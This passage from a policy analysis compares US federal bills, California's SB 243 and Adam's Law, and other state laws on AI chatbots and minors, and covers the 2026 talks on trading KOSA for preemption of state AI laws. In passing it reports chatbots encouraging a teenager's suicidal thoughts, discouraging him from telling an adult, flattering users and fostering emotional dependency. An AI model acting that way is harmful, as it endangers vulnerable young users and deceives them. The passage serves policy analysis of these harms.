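| | KIDS Act, Title IV | CHATBOT Act | Youth AI Privacy Act | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Consumer chatbots, except chat functions incidental to another service | Services whose primary function is an open-ended chatbot | Chatbots that simulate interpersonal interaction, on any service | Chatbots in general for age checks; companion chatbots for the ban |
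| Minors protected | Under 17 | Under 18, with stricter rules under 13 | Under 18 | Under 18 |
| How age is established | No required check; what the company should have known | No required check; what circumstances imply | No required check; what circumstances imply | Age verification |
| Main bans | False claims to be a licensed professional | Advertising based on minors' data | All advertising, profiling, notifications, rewards, typing bubbles | Companion chatbots for minors |
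| What parents control | No chatbot settings; consent to data collection under 14, through Title VI | Access, time, purchases, memory; can read conversations on a family account | Longer memory | No say over the ban |
| Response to suicidal talk | Show a crisis hotline | Refer to crisis resources; notify parents on a family account | None specified | Fines for offering chatbots that encourage suicide |
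| Who enforces | FTC and state attorneys general | FTC; state attorneys general for account and consent rules | FTC and state attorneys general; no private lawsuits | US and state attorneys general |
| Effect on state law | Floor | Some preemption, which an industry group wants to change | Floor | Seems to leave stricter state laws in force |
| Last recorded step | Referred in the Senate, July 13 | Committee approval, August 5 | Committee approval, August 5 | Senate calendar, May 11 |

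Some of the differences would cause trouble if Congress passed several of these bills. A 16-year-old would count as a minor under all of them, but a 17-year-old would no longer get the KIDS Act's hotline notice while still needing a parent's consent under the CHATBOT Act. The CHATBOT Act lets parents decide how long a chatbot remembers, and its April text sets no maximum, while Markey's substitute sets a 30-day limit. The same committee approved both bills on the same day. A single package would not remove such conflicts automatically, since the KIDS Act itself uses two definitions of knowledge, but it would give one group of drafters the job of finding them.

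### One teenager under four bills

A hypothetical 15-year-old uses a general-purpose assistant for homework and gave her real age when she registered. On Tuesday night she tells it that she has been thinking about killing herself. On Wednesday night she writes only that she is tired of everything, and asks for help finishing an essay. KOSA probably would not cover the assistant, so how the law would treat these conversations depends on the chatbot bills.

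Under the KIDS Act, an AI assistant must show a girl a crisis hotline when she mentions suicide. The act has no rule for the rest of the conversation, and nobody tells her parents. If she does not mention suicide the next day, the assistant has no new duty.

Under the **CHATBOT Act**, she can have the account only if a parent agreed to it. On Tuesday, the company must refer her to crisis resources and make reasonable efforts to prevent replies that would help her harm herself. If she has a family account, her parents receive an alert and can read both conversations, so they may connect Wednesday's message with Tuesday's. If a parent consented but she has no family account, the company does not have to send an alert.

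The **Youth AI Privacy Act** requires no particular response on Tuesday. By Wednesday night, more than 12 hours have passed, so a new session begins and the assistant can no longer draw on what she said on Tuesday. "Tired of everything" then looks like an ordinary complaint about schoolwork. The company could still have staff review the earlier messages, because the substitute allows it to address identified risks. The session rule would also make it harder for her to come to depend on the assistant over several months.

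Under the **GUARD Act**, the company would have to verify her age. She could still use the assistant for her essay if it does not count as a companion. But her message on Tuesday starts an emotional interaction, and a cautious company might end the conversation just after she has told someone for the first time. Giving her a hotline number would make the ending less abrupt, but there is little evidence that teenagers call hotlines because a chatbot told them to.

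The CHATBOT Act would help this girl most if her parents set up a family account and respond well. The KIDS Act offers modest minimum protections that don't depend on her parents. Any duty triggered by a mention of suicide also depends on the software recognizing it. Chatbots often missed indirect signs of suicide risk in the SAFE-Teen tests, so Wednesday's message would be hard to catch under any of the four bills.

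### Objections and replies

**Parental access.** The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that letting parents see conversations can endanger some teenagers. A teenager may be asking a chatbot what to do about a violent father or how to come out to their parents as gay. The CHATBOT Act's access provision treats a nine-year-old and a 17-year-old the same. Even in a safe home, a teenager who knows a parent can read everything may stop confiding in the chatbot or move to an app that ignores the law.

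Supporters can reply that secrecy can also be dangerous. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations only after he died, and most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody. The bill also lets parents of teenagers consent without opening a family account, which would keep the conversations private, but the parents most likely to misuse access are the least likely to choose that option.

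A better compromise would require alerts like those OpenAI already sends to linked parents, let parents read transcripts only for younger children, and allow trained reviewers to contact another adult or a crisis service if a parent appears to be the threat. This would not help a teenager whose distress the software misses, but it would protect privacy much more than giving parents full access to transcripts.

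Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* that adults would have to hand over identifying information to show that they are not minors. The bill states that it does not require this, and that teenagers and parents need not provide government identification for consent. In practice, though, a company that must get parental consent for every known teenager has a strong reason to find out who is a teenager. The Electronic Frontier Foundation makes a similar argument about the KIDS Act's "should have known" standard. The objection applies most clearly to the GUARD Act. Its sponsors can answer that asking users to state their age keeps few younger children out.

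The Reason Foundation also warns that the CHATBOT Act would write one arrangement of accounts and settings into law, though chatbots keep changing. A ban on typing bubbles, as in Markey's bill, could look dated once most teenagers talk to chatbots by voice. But specific rules are easy to check. Anyone can see whether an app sends a child notifications, whereas regulators and companies could argue for years about whether its design was reasonable. A broader duty would adapt better as chatbots change but would give companies less certainty. Congress could combine the two approaches by banning a short list of features and letting the FTC update it.

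**Free speech.** Carolyn Iodice of FIRE, a free-speech group, says the KIDS Act would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet." NetChoice, a technology trade group, prefers the House bill to the Senate's KOSA but expects both to fail in court. The legal risk varies by provision. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts may apply a lenient test to factual and uncontroversial notices about a commercial product. A notice that a chatbot is an AI probably qualifies. Some limits on design features may not restrict speech at all, so a ban on badges should be fairly safe. A law that keeps minors from an entire kind of conversation, as the GUARD Act would, is much more vulnerable to a challenge, particularly if judges decide that a chatbot's replies are protected speech.

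Liu reports that eight organizations, including the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, objected that the Senate bills lack AI rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data that apply to people of all ages. This gap matters because many of the users in the OpenAI suits were adults. Supporters can answer that Congress has found it easier to agree on protecting children and that a narrower law is more likely to pass. But neither crisis referral nor a ban on hidden advertising needs an age limit, and applying them to everyone would avoid having to determine which users are minors.

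## California and other states: separate chatbot laws

While Congress debated its bills, at least 15 states enacted chatbot laws. California is the clearest example of regulating chatbots and social media separately, because it has passed several statutes devoted to each.

### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and smart-speaker voice assistants that don't form relationships with users.

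Its main requirements are:

- The company must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- The company may not offer the chatbot at all without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish its details.
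- If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and remind the user of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures against sexual images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
- From July 1, 2027, the company must report its protocols and its yearly number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.
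- Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

The right to sue goes further than the main bills in Congress, but the rules for minors are narrow. A chatbot could exchange romantic messages with a 14-year-old in a text conversation without clearly breaking them. The crisis protocol would have mattered more than these rules in Sewell Setzer's case, because he had told a chatbot character about his suicidal thoughts.

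### Whether the definition covers ChatGPT

ChatGPT probably is a companion chatbot under SB 243. It replies in a human-like way, some users confide in it, and its memory lets it continue a relationship across conversations. The productivity exemption applies to bots used "only" for such purposes, so it doesn't cover a product that corrects homework and also comforts lonely teenagers. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that unless a chatbot falls under an exemption, its purpose does not decide whether the law covers it.

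OpenAI could argue that remembering facts about someone is not the same as sustaining a relationship, especially if the user has turned memory off. But the definition depends on what the system can do, so coverage does not change with each user's behavior. This avoids a problem with the federal GUARD Act, under which ChatGPT might have become a companion partway through Adam Raine's use of it.

California's next chatbot law supports this reading because it uses the same definition and the legislature named it after Adam, who used ChatGPT. No reports of a court ruling on the question had appeared by early December 2026.

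### Why Newsom vetoed the stricter bill

Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025) would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, engaging in sexual conversation, or putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety.

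Newsom supported the bill's aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He thought teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. His objection has a sound technical basis, because developers can make harmful replies rare but cannot rule them out. Even the safest model in the SAFE-Teen tests failed some criteria. Excluding minors might have been the only sure way to comply.

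Technology trade groups also objected to the accuracy rule, giving the example of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa. Supporters could reply that the legislature had already narrowed the bill to the most harmful behavior. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign", and KQED reports that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill. The lobbying may have influenced Newsom, but his objection could still be right.

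### The rival ballot measures

Californians can vote directly on a proposed law if its supporters collect enough signatures. After the veto, Common Sense Media and OpenAI planned competing measures for 2026. OpenAI's proposal largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's added new restrictions, according to CalMatters (2026). Under the terms of each, if voters approved both, the measure with more "yes" votes would win, so OpenAI's could have displaced the stricter one.

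On January 9, 2026, the two organizations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require age assurance and parental controls, ban advertising targeted at children, and prevent chatbots from manipulating them through emotional dependency or simulated romance.

Other child-safety groups objected to the compromise. In March, a coalition that included EPIC (2026) urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. Another critic told LAist that if voters approved the measure, later changes would need a two-thirds vote in the legislature. This was a serious drawback for a law about products that change every few months.

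The measure needed 546,651 valid signatures, and there were no reports that it reached the November ballot. Legislation seems to have replaced it. By April, legislators were advancing two bills as successors to AB 1064, and OpenAI supported SB 1119, the one that became law.

### Adam's Law

SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", passed the California Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027.

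The law addresses Newsom's objection to AB 1064 by requiring "reasonable measures" against harmful behavior instead of a chatbot incapable of it. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has a longer list of harmful behaviors than AB 1064. The list includes excessive flattery, simulated romance, claims to be conscious, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It also includes discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about a safety concern, which the Raines say ChatGPT did.

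Minors' accounts must have memory and notifications off by default, and a default limit of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The daily limit matches the one in Meta's settlement with the states, so Instagram and ChatGPT now have the same default daily limit in California, though from different legal sources. California's memory restriction, unlike the one in Senator Markey's federal bill, exempts information needed for the child's safety.

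When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text of California's law lets a company either notify a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. This is more choice than Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which reports that companies must alert parents to such a threat. A company must try to tell a parent if it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

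Companies must either use an age signal from the device or app store to identify minors or give every user the children's protections. A separate 2025 law on apps in general created the signal. Ambrose, who opposes checking every user's age, recommends a similar "child flag" that parents could choose to set on a device. Separate chatbot and social media laws can therefore still use the same method to establish age.

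Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. The amendment history published by CalMatters (2026) shows that an earlier version imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, and let families seek punitive damages. The final law drops both provisions, but it preserves part of the general duty by requiring companies to assess a new chatbot's risks to children before releasing it and to reasonably reduce any they find.

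Families can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Independent audits start by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares small companies a large expense. It also leaves many companion apps unaudited, even though tests have found weaker safeguards in companions than in general assistants.

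SB 1119 also appears to leave a gap between the old rules and the new ones, because it deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors as soon as it takes effect. If that happens on January 1, 2027, as is usual for California laws, companies will have no state duty to give minors the three-hour reminders until the new rules begin in July.

### California's social media laws in court

Adam's Law was one of 13 child-safety bills that Newsom signed that day. Another, AB 1709, requires social media companies to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or keep those users off the service. A third lets the state penalize large platforms up to $1 million per child for negligent harm, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Meta criticized the restrictions on feeds, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked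 Newsom to veto AB 1709, while OpenAI backed the chatbot bill.

Opponents have repeatedly challenged California's social media laws in court. A federal appeals court blocked a risk assessment requirement in the state's 2022 children's design code. Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again* (2024) reports that the trade group NetChoice sued in November 2024 over SB 976, which restricts "addictive feeds" for minors. In October 2026 NetChoice challenged a law requiring mental health warnings on social media. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* quotes the group's argument that the state cannot force companies to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. A court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

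There were no prominent reports of a challenge to a state chatbot law by early December 2026. SB 243 may be a less attractive target because its main notice states a fact, that the chatbot is not human. The law's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is closer to the disputed social media labels, though much milder.

Adam's Law is more vulnerable to a legal challenge. It requires a risk assessment, as the design code did, and its rules on flattery and romance govern the content of replies. No one has sued over it so far, but that is weak evidence that it would survive a challenge. NetChoice sued over the social media warning law about a year after Newsom signed it, shortly before it was due to take effect, and could do the same with Adam's Law.

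### Laws in other states

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states, including some with a narrower subject, such as Utah's on mental health chatbots. The list predates Adam's Law and a New York law signed in October, which bring the total to at least 18 laws in the same 15 states.

Most companion chatbot laws combine disclosure, a crisis protocol and limits on what a chatbot may do with minors. The details differ, as this comparison of reminders from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows.

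| Required reminder that the chatbot is an AI | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

All these states require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this requirement to threats against other people, while Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. Most of the states also restrict sexual content, romance and emotional manipulation in chats with minors. Some require companies to establish users' ages first, while others rely on what a company knows about a user's age or protect users of all ages.

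The laws also cover different products. According to the lawyer Eichen, the broadest definitions are in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which regulate publicly available services that mainly simulate human conversation, even if they are not companion chatbots.

New York's chatbot law is among the strictest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human, building emotional dependency and sexually explicit conversation. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one without government identification, and must then delete the age data. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from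 AI chatbots* (2026).

In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Business Council of New York State argues that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, much the same objection that Newsom made to AB 1064. Companies could respond to the law by excluding New York's teenagers, which would support the objection, or by changing their chatbots, which would give other states a reason to copy the law.

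### Evidence of effect

There is almost no public evidence yet on whether these laws work. SB 243 has been in force for less than a year, and companies' first reports are not due until July 2027. Even then, the number of crisis referrals will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more users are in distress, that more people use the chatbot, or that the chatbot has become better at recognizing danger. The reports also won't show whether users contacted the crisis service they were referred to. California would learn more if it required companies to report how often users open a crisis link and to test their chatbots on the same simulated conversations every year.

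### The complaint about differing laws

Companies object that they must follow a different set of rules in each state. Gluck and Fryc describe an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape", in which the same chatbot may meet one state's definition but not another's. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns businesses of statutory damages, possible class actions and scrutiny from attorneys general. The law firm adds that a business could face these risks even if it uses another company's chatbot, though it may know little about how the chatbot works.

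Supporters reply that states acted because Congress had not. Padilla, who wrote both SB 243 and Adam's Law, says California is "filling the regulatory void". MultiState finds that the states are converging on similar rules, which weakens the complaint.

The differences matter more for some rules than for others. A company can satisfy every reminder law in the table by showing all users a notice each hour, though this will annoy some adults. Age-check rules are harder to meet with one system because California relies on a signal from the device or app store, while New York requires a choice of methods and deletion of the data. OpenAI can pay engineers and lawyers to handle both, but a small developer might leave one of the states or stop serving minors.

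A federal ceiling would solve this problem, while a floor like the KIDS Act's would not. But if Congress set the ceiling at the level of that act's chatbot title, minors in California and New York would lose protections their legislatures have already passed.

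## The offer to trade KOSA for preemption of state AI laws

In June 2026 the White House began negotiating a deal in which Congress would block state AI laws for three years and pass KOSA and two other measures in return. Congress had already refused to block them without such a bargain. The deal stalled over the summer, and by early December neither KOSA nor a general preemption of state AI laws had become law. KOSA's main sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, will leave the Senate in January.

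### How child safety became the price

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz championed the idea in the Senate, where Blackburn was the main obstacle. The two agreed on a five-year version that would have exempted state child-safety laws that did not unduly burden AI. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. She argued that Congress should pass federal protections such as KOSA before it stopped states from protecting their own residents.

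The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had liked the compromise had little reason to defend it once it was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. But Republican leaders had learned that a few of their own senators could stop preemption over child safety, and Blackburn had told them what she wanted in exchange for supporting it.

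They tried again that autumn without meeting her terms, and that attempt failed too. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new preemption language.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. He also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave state child-safety protections alone. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move toward preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President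 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The order did not slow the states much. They had enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, by Stan's count, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly passing such laws.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that burden developers and to adopt some protections for children. Under the framework, states could still enforce their general child-protection laws against AI companies.

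Blackburn released her own draft the same month, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combines KOSA with a separate duty of care for chatbot developers. The chatbot duty matters because KOSA probably does not cover ChatGPT. The draft was both a single package of social media and chatbot law and an opening bid in a trade, since it offered the administration a national AI law.

### The June terms

By June the White House was negotiating with Blackburn. The package, as Stan describes it, would have preempted state AI laws for three years. In exchange, Congress would have passed three measures:

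- KOSA
- the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from AI-generated imitations of themselves
- a federal requirement to verify users' ages online

The package would also have formally established a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and required certain developers to address risks before releasing a model.

The age requirement went further than KOSA, which expressly imposes no duty to verify ages. On chatbots, the reported terms seem to have been weaker than Blackburn's March draft, because they did not mention its duty of care for chatbot developers. If negotiators had dropped that duty, states would have given up their AI laws mainly in exchange for a social media law. Teenagers would have been safer on platforms such as Instagram, but the rules for chatbots such as ChatGPT would have been weaker.

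Blackburn's office said the deal would not be "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". A spokesperson told reporters that the deal would preempt state laws only on particular subjects. That was some reassurance, but how much depended on the list of subjects, which the office did not publish.

The administration seemed serious about finding votes. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it met with conservative advocacy groups, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and with the nonpartisan Rape, Abuse and Incest National Network. It also reportedly met with Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Officials would not say whether they supported any individual bill. Blackburn had her own motive, because she was running for governor of Tennessee and Trump had not yet endorsed anyone in the Republican primary.

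Meta also moved to support KOSA. After losing two jury trials in March, the company may have concluded that some kind of federal duty was coming. It also stood to gain from a deal that preempted state AI laws, since state chatbot laws apply to its AI characters. Its support is therefore weak evidence that KOSA would be easy on social media companies, as some critics suspect, and equally weak evidence that Meta had come to agree with the bill's aims.

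Congress was also considering a different bargain. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft that would block some state laws for three years in exchange for rules on catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut the plan within a week. The two representatives later introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Supporters of preemption now had two proposals to choose from, which weakened Blackburn's claim that preemption had to come with KOSA.

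### From the White House meeting to the midterms

Trump met Blackburn, Cruz and other Republican senators on July 20 but did not endorse the package. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) cites conflicting accounts of Cruz's position. Politico's sources said he doubted the package could pass the Senate, while Punchbowl News reported afterwards that he would back it. Blackburn said she hoped to finish the agreement by the end of the year, but the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left.

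Cruz had planned a committee session on AI bills for late July but canceled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On August 5, his committee approved KOSA and the chatbot bills without the rest of Blackburn's package.

A third version of the bargain emerged in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were drafting a bill for the most advanced AI models. The bill would impose a duty of care on their developers, let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and override state AI laws.

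This duty of care has little in common with KOSA's. It would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and Cruz gave biological and nuclear threats as examples. A chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicidal thoughts would not be a catastrophe in that sense. The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether states would keep their child-safety laws. If they did not, they would lose those laws without getting KOSA in return.

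Senators in the talks soon disagreed about how far the bill should go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), which nonetheless called it the most likely vehicle for action that year. By September 28, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Two days later Senator Rand Paul blocked the attempt to pass KOSA by unanimous consent.

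### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, according to a report the next day (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), and take control in January. Blackburn won the governorship of Tennessee with 45.5% of the vote. Either she or the current governor will appoint her successor in the Senate, depending on when she resigns (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*). Klobuchar is also leaving the Senate, having won the governorship of Minnesota. The trade has therefore lost its main sponsor, Blackburn, and the September draft has lost its senior Democrat, Klobuchar.

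Duball noted in July that Blackburn might, as governor, promote the kind of state laws that her package would have restrained. She would then have a direct interest in how much freedom a federal law leaves Tennessee.

There were no reports of new talks on the KOSA trade by December 5. The current Congress could in theory still pass it before January 3, but Trump has not endorsed it and the House has not accepted KOSA's duty of care.

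In the next Congress, Democrats will have less reason to offer preemption in return for child-safety rules. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) lists their priorities as data center costs, independent testing of advanced models and clearer liability for AI companies. The liability plan could help families sue chatbot companies, though it is not aimed specifically at children. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that the party wanted to act on AI, citing the speed of its development.

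Trump will still be president, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. KOSA's 75 Senate cosponsors would be more than enough in the Senate if all of them, or their successors, voted to override, but there is no comparable count for the House. Preemption could therefore return as a condition of Trump's signature. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that Congress will pass a strong AI safety law early in 2027 with narrower preemption than the FRONTIER Act's. He made this prediction the morning after the election, and it depends on Trump signing the kind of law he has so far opposed.

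### Which state laws a preemption clause would remove

States have several kinds of law that affect AI, and a preemption clause can treat them differently. Some laws regulate how companies develop powerful models. California, for example, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Others, including the chatbot laws in at least 15 states, regulate a particular use of AI. A third group, including consumer protection and negligence law, applies to every business and is not specific to AI.

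The original 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws written for AI, including chatbot laws. It would mostly have spared general laws, which are the basis for the Raines' suit and most of the states' claims against OpenAI. A family could probably still have sued after a death, but a state could not have told the company in advance what safeguards to build.

The value of a child-safety exception depends on its wording.

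- An exception for general laws that protect children, as in the March framework, would let a state prosecute someone for AI-generated abuse images. It probably would not save a law written specifically for chatbots.
- An exception for any state law on child safety, as the executive order describes, would save most rules for minors' accounts. It might not save rules that protect users of every age.
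- The exception that Blackburn and Cruz negotiated in 2025 would have saved a child-safety law only if it did not burden AI unduly. Companies could have challenged each law on that ground, and a state might have had to wait years for an answer.

### Two wordings and one crisis protocol

The crisis protocol that California's SB 243 requires for users of all ages provides a useful test.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 243 would probably remain enforceable, because its protocol requirement applies to the company that operates a chatbot, which may not have developed the model. The operator can also meet much of the requirement without changing the model, for example by adding software that detects a suicidal message and displays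 a hotline number.

A company could still contest the protocol's requirement to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. In the SAFE-Teen tests, a safety instruction made chatbots no better at noticing indirect signs of suicide risk, so preventing some harmful replies may require changes in training. The company could argue that a law targets model development if the only way to comply is to retrain the model. That argument seems weak, because the word "targeting" suggests that a law's aim matters more than its side effects. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the clause more loosely, as covering laws "related to AI development". If Congress used those words, the company would have a much better case.

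The second wording comes from the early version of the House chatbot title, the SAFE BOTs Act, which would have barred state laws on the matters it covered. California's protocol deals with the same matter as that title's hotline requirement, so it would probably be preempted for minors, although it requires much more. The federal title has no crisis rule for adults, so a court might leave California's protocol in force for them, which would give adults more protection than minors.

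The table shows how both wordings would apply to other state rules if the federal law contained the House chatbot title and no child-safety exception.

| State rule | Bar on laws "targeting the development of AI models" | Bar on state laws on the same matters |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol (California) | Probably survives | Probably falls for minors |
| Risk assessment before a chatbot's release (California, from July 2027) | Uncertain, since it applies before the public uses the product | Probably survives |
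| Ban on building emotional dependency in minors (New York) | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Regular reminder that the chatbot is an AI (at least 11 states) | Survives | Probably falls for minors |
| Negligence and consumer protection suits | Survive | Probably survive |

A same-matter clause thus does the most damage where Congress has written a weak rule, because that rule replaces a stronger state one. State rules stay in force where Congress has written nothing. A legislator who wanted to protect SB 243 could accept the first wording with few changes. The second wording would need an added sentence letting states set stricter rules for minors, which would make the federal rule a minimum rather than a maximum.

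### Arguments for the trade

Supporters' best argument is that preemption cannot pass without child-safety provisions. The moratorium lost 99–1, and the attempt that followed it also failed. If Congress is going to override state AI laws, child-safety advocates may do better to demand major concessions than to stay out of the talks and get nothing. That danger seems real, since the September draft would have overridden state laws without including KOSA. But the argument depends on preemption coming anyway, which looks less likely after the midterms.

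KOSA also needs to be attached to a larger bill that leaders are determined to pass, because wide support in the Senate has not been enough to make it law. House Republican leaders might plausibly have accepted the duty of care, which they had left out of their own bill, if it had come in a package the president wanted. Nobody tested this, because the president never endorsed the package.

The terms also favored child safety, because the preemption would have lasted three years while KOSA would have been permanent. If the two had taken effect together, states could have regained their powers in 2029 with KOSA still in force.

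But most of KOSA would apply only 18 months after enactment. If preemption had begun at once, minors could have had neither the state protections nor most of the federal ones for the first half of the three years. Congress could have avoided this gap by starting both on the same date. Companies would also have spent the three years lobbying for an extension.

The third argument is that one national rule would be easier to follow. A small developer could comply with one law more cheaply than with 18. Blackburn's office made a similar argument when it spoke of national AI standards. But the trade might not have produced a single rule even for children. KOSA as introduced lets states pass stricter social media laws, so Meta would still have faced California's. Congress would also have had to include a national chatbot rule in the package, and the reported June terms did not clearly contain one.

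### Objections to the trade

Senator Cantwell supports KOSA, but she refused to tie it to "bad AI policy", meaning the preemption of state AI laws. Her position makes sense if she expected another chance to pass KOSA, and her party's victory has given her one. Refusing was riskier in July, when nobody knew which party would control the next Congress and every year of delay left minors without the federal duty.

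Parents' groups feared losing state protections that several families who had lost children helped to win. The fear was reasonable because Adam's Law limits flattery and emotional dependence in chatbots, while KOSA would probably not require the same of ChatGPT. A parent mainly worried about Instagram might still have gained from the trade, particularly in a state with no social media law.

Free-speech advocates disliked the child-safety side of the trade as much as the preemption side. FIRE warned that the bills together "would fundamentally change the internet as we know it". It raised the familiar objection to KOSA's duty of care and also argued that mandatory age verification would effectively end anonymous use of the internet. The age-verification argument is stronger against the June package than against KOSA alone.

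This opposition also shows a practical weakness of trades, which is that either half can lose votes. Senators who reject KOSA on free-speech grounds, such as Paul, would have had a reason to vote against the package, and so would senators who want to protect their states' laws. Thune himself warned that many senators were worried about "not trampling state's rights". A package gains votes only if more senators support it because they badly want one half than oppose it because of the other.

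The last objection is that the child-safety bills could pass alone. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, called the Commerce Committee's August votes the committee's most serious effort of the year to regulate social media. The Judiciary Committee had already approved the GUARD Act, the bill to keep minors off companion chatbots. Both bills advanced without a promise about state AI laws.

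Voting for a bill in committee commits members to little, however, because they know the full Senate may never take it up. After August, KOSA still had to pass the House, and the two chambers would have to settle their differences, as Hagen (2026) pointed out in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The GUARD Act had waited for a floor vote since May. Still, both bills had enough support for Senate leaders to schedule votes if they chose to, and spending several days of floor time on KOSA would be a much smaller sacrifice than suspending state AI laws for three years.

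## Britain and Australia: one regulator for social media and chatbots

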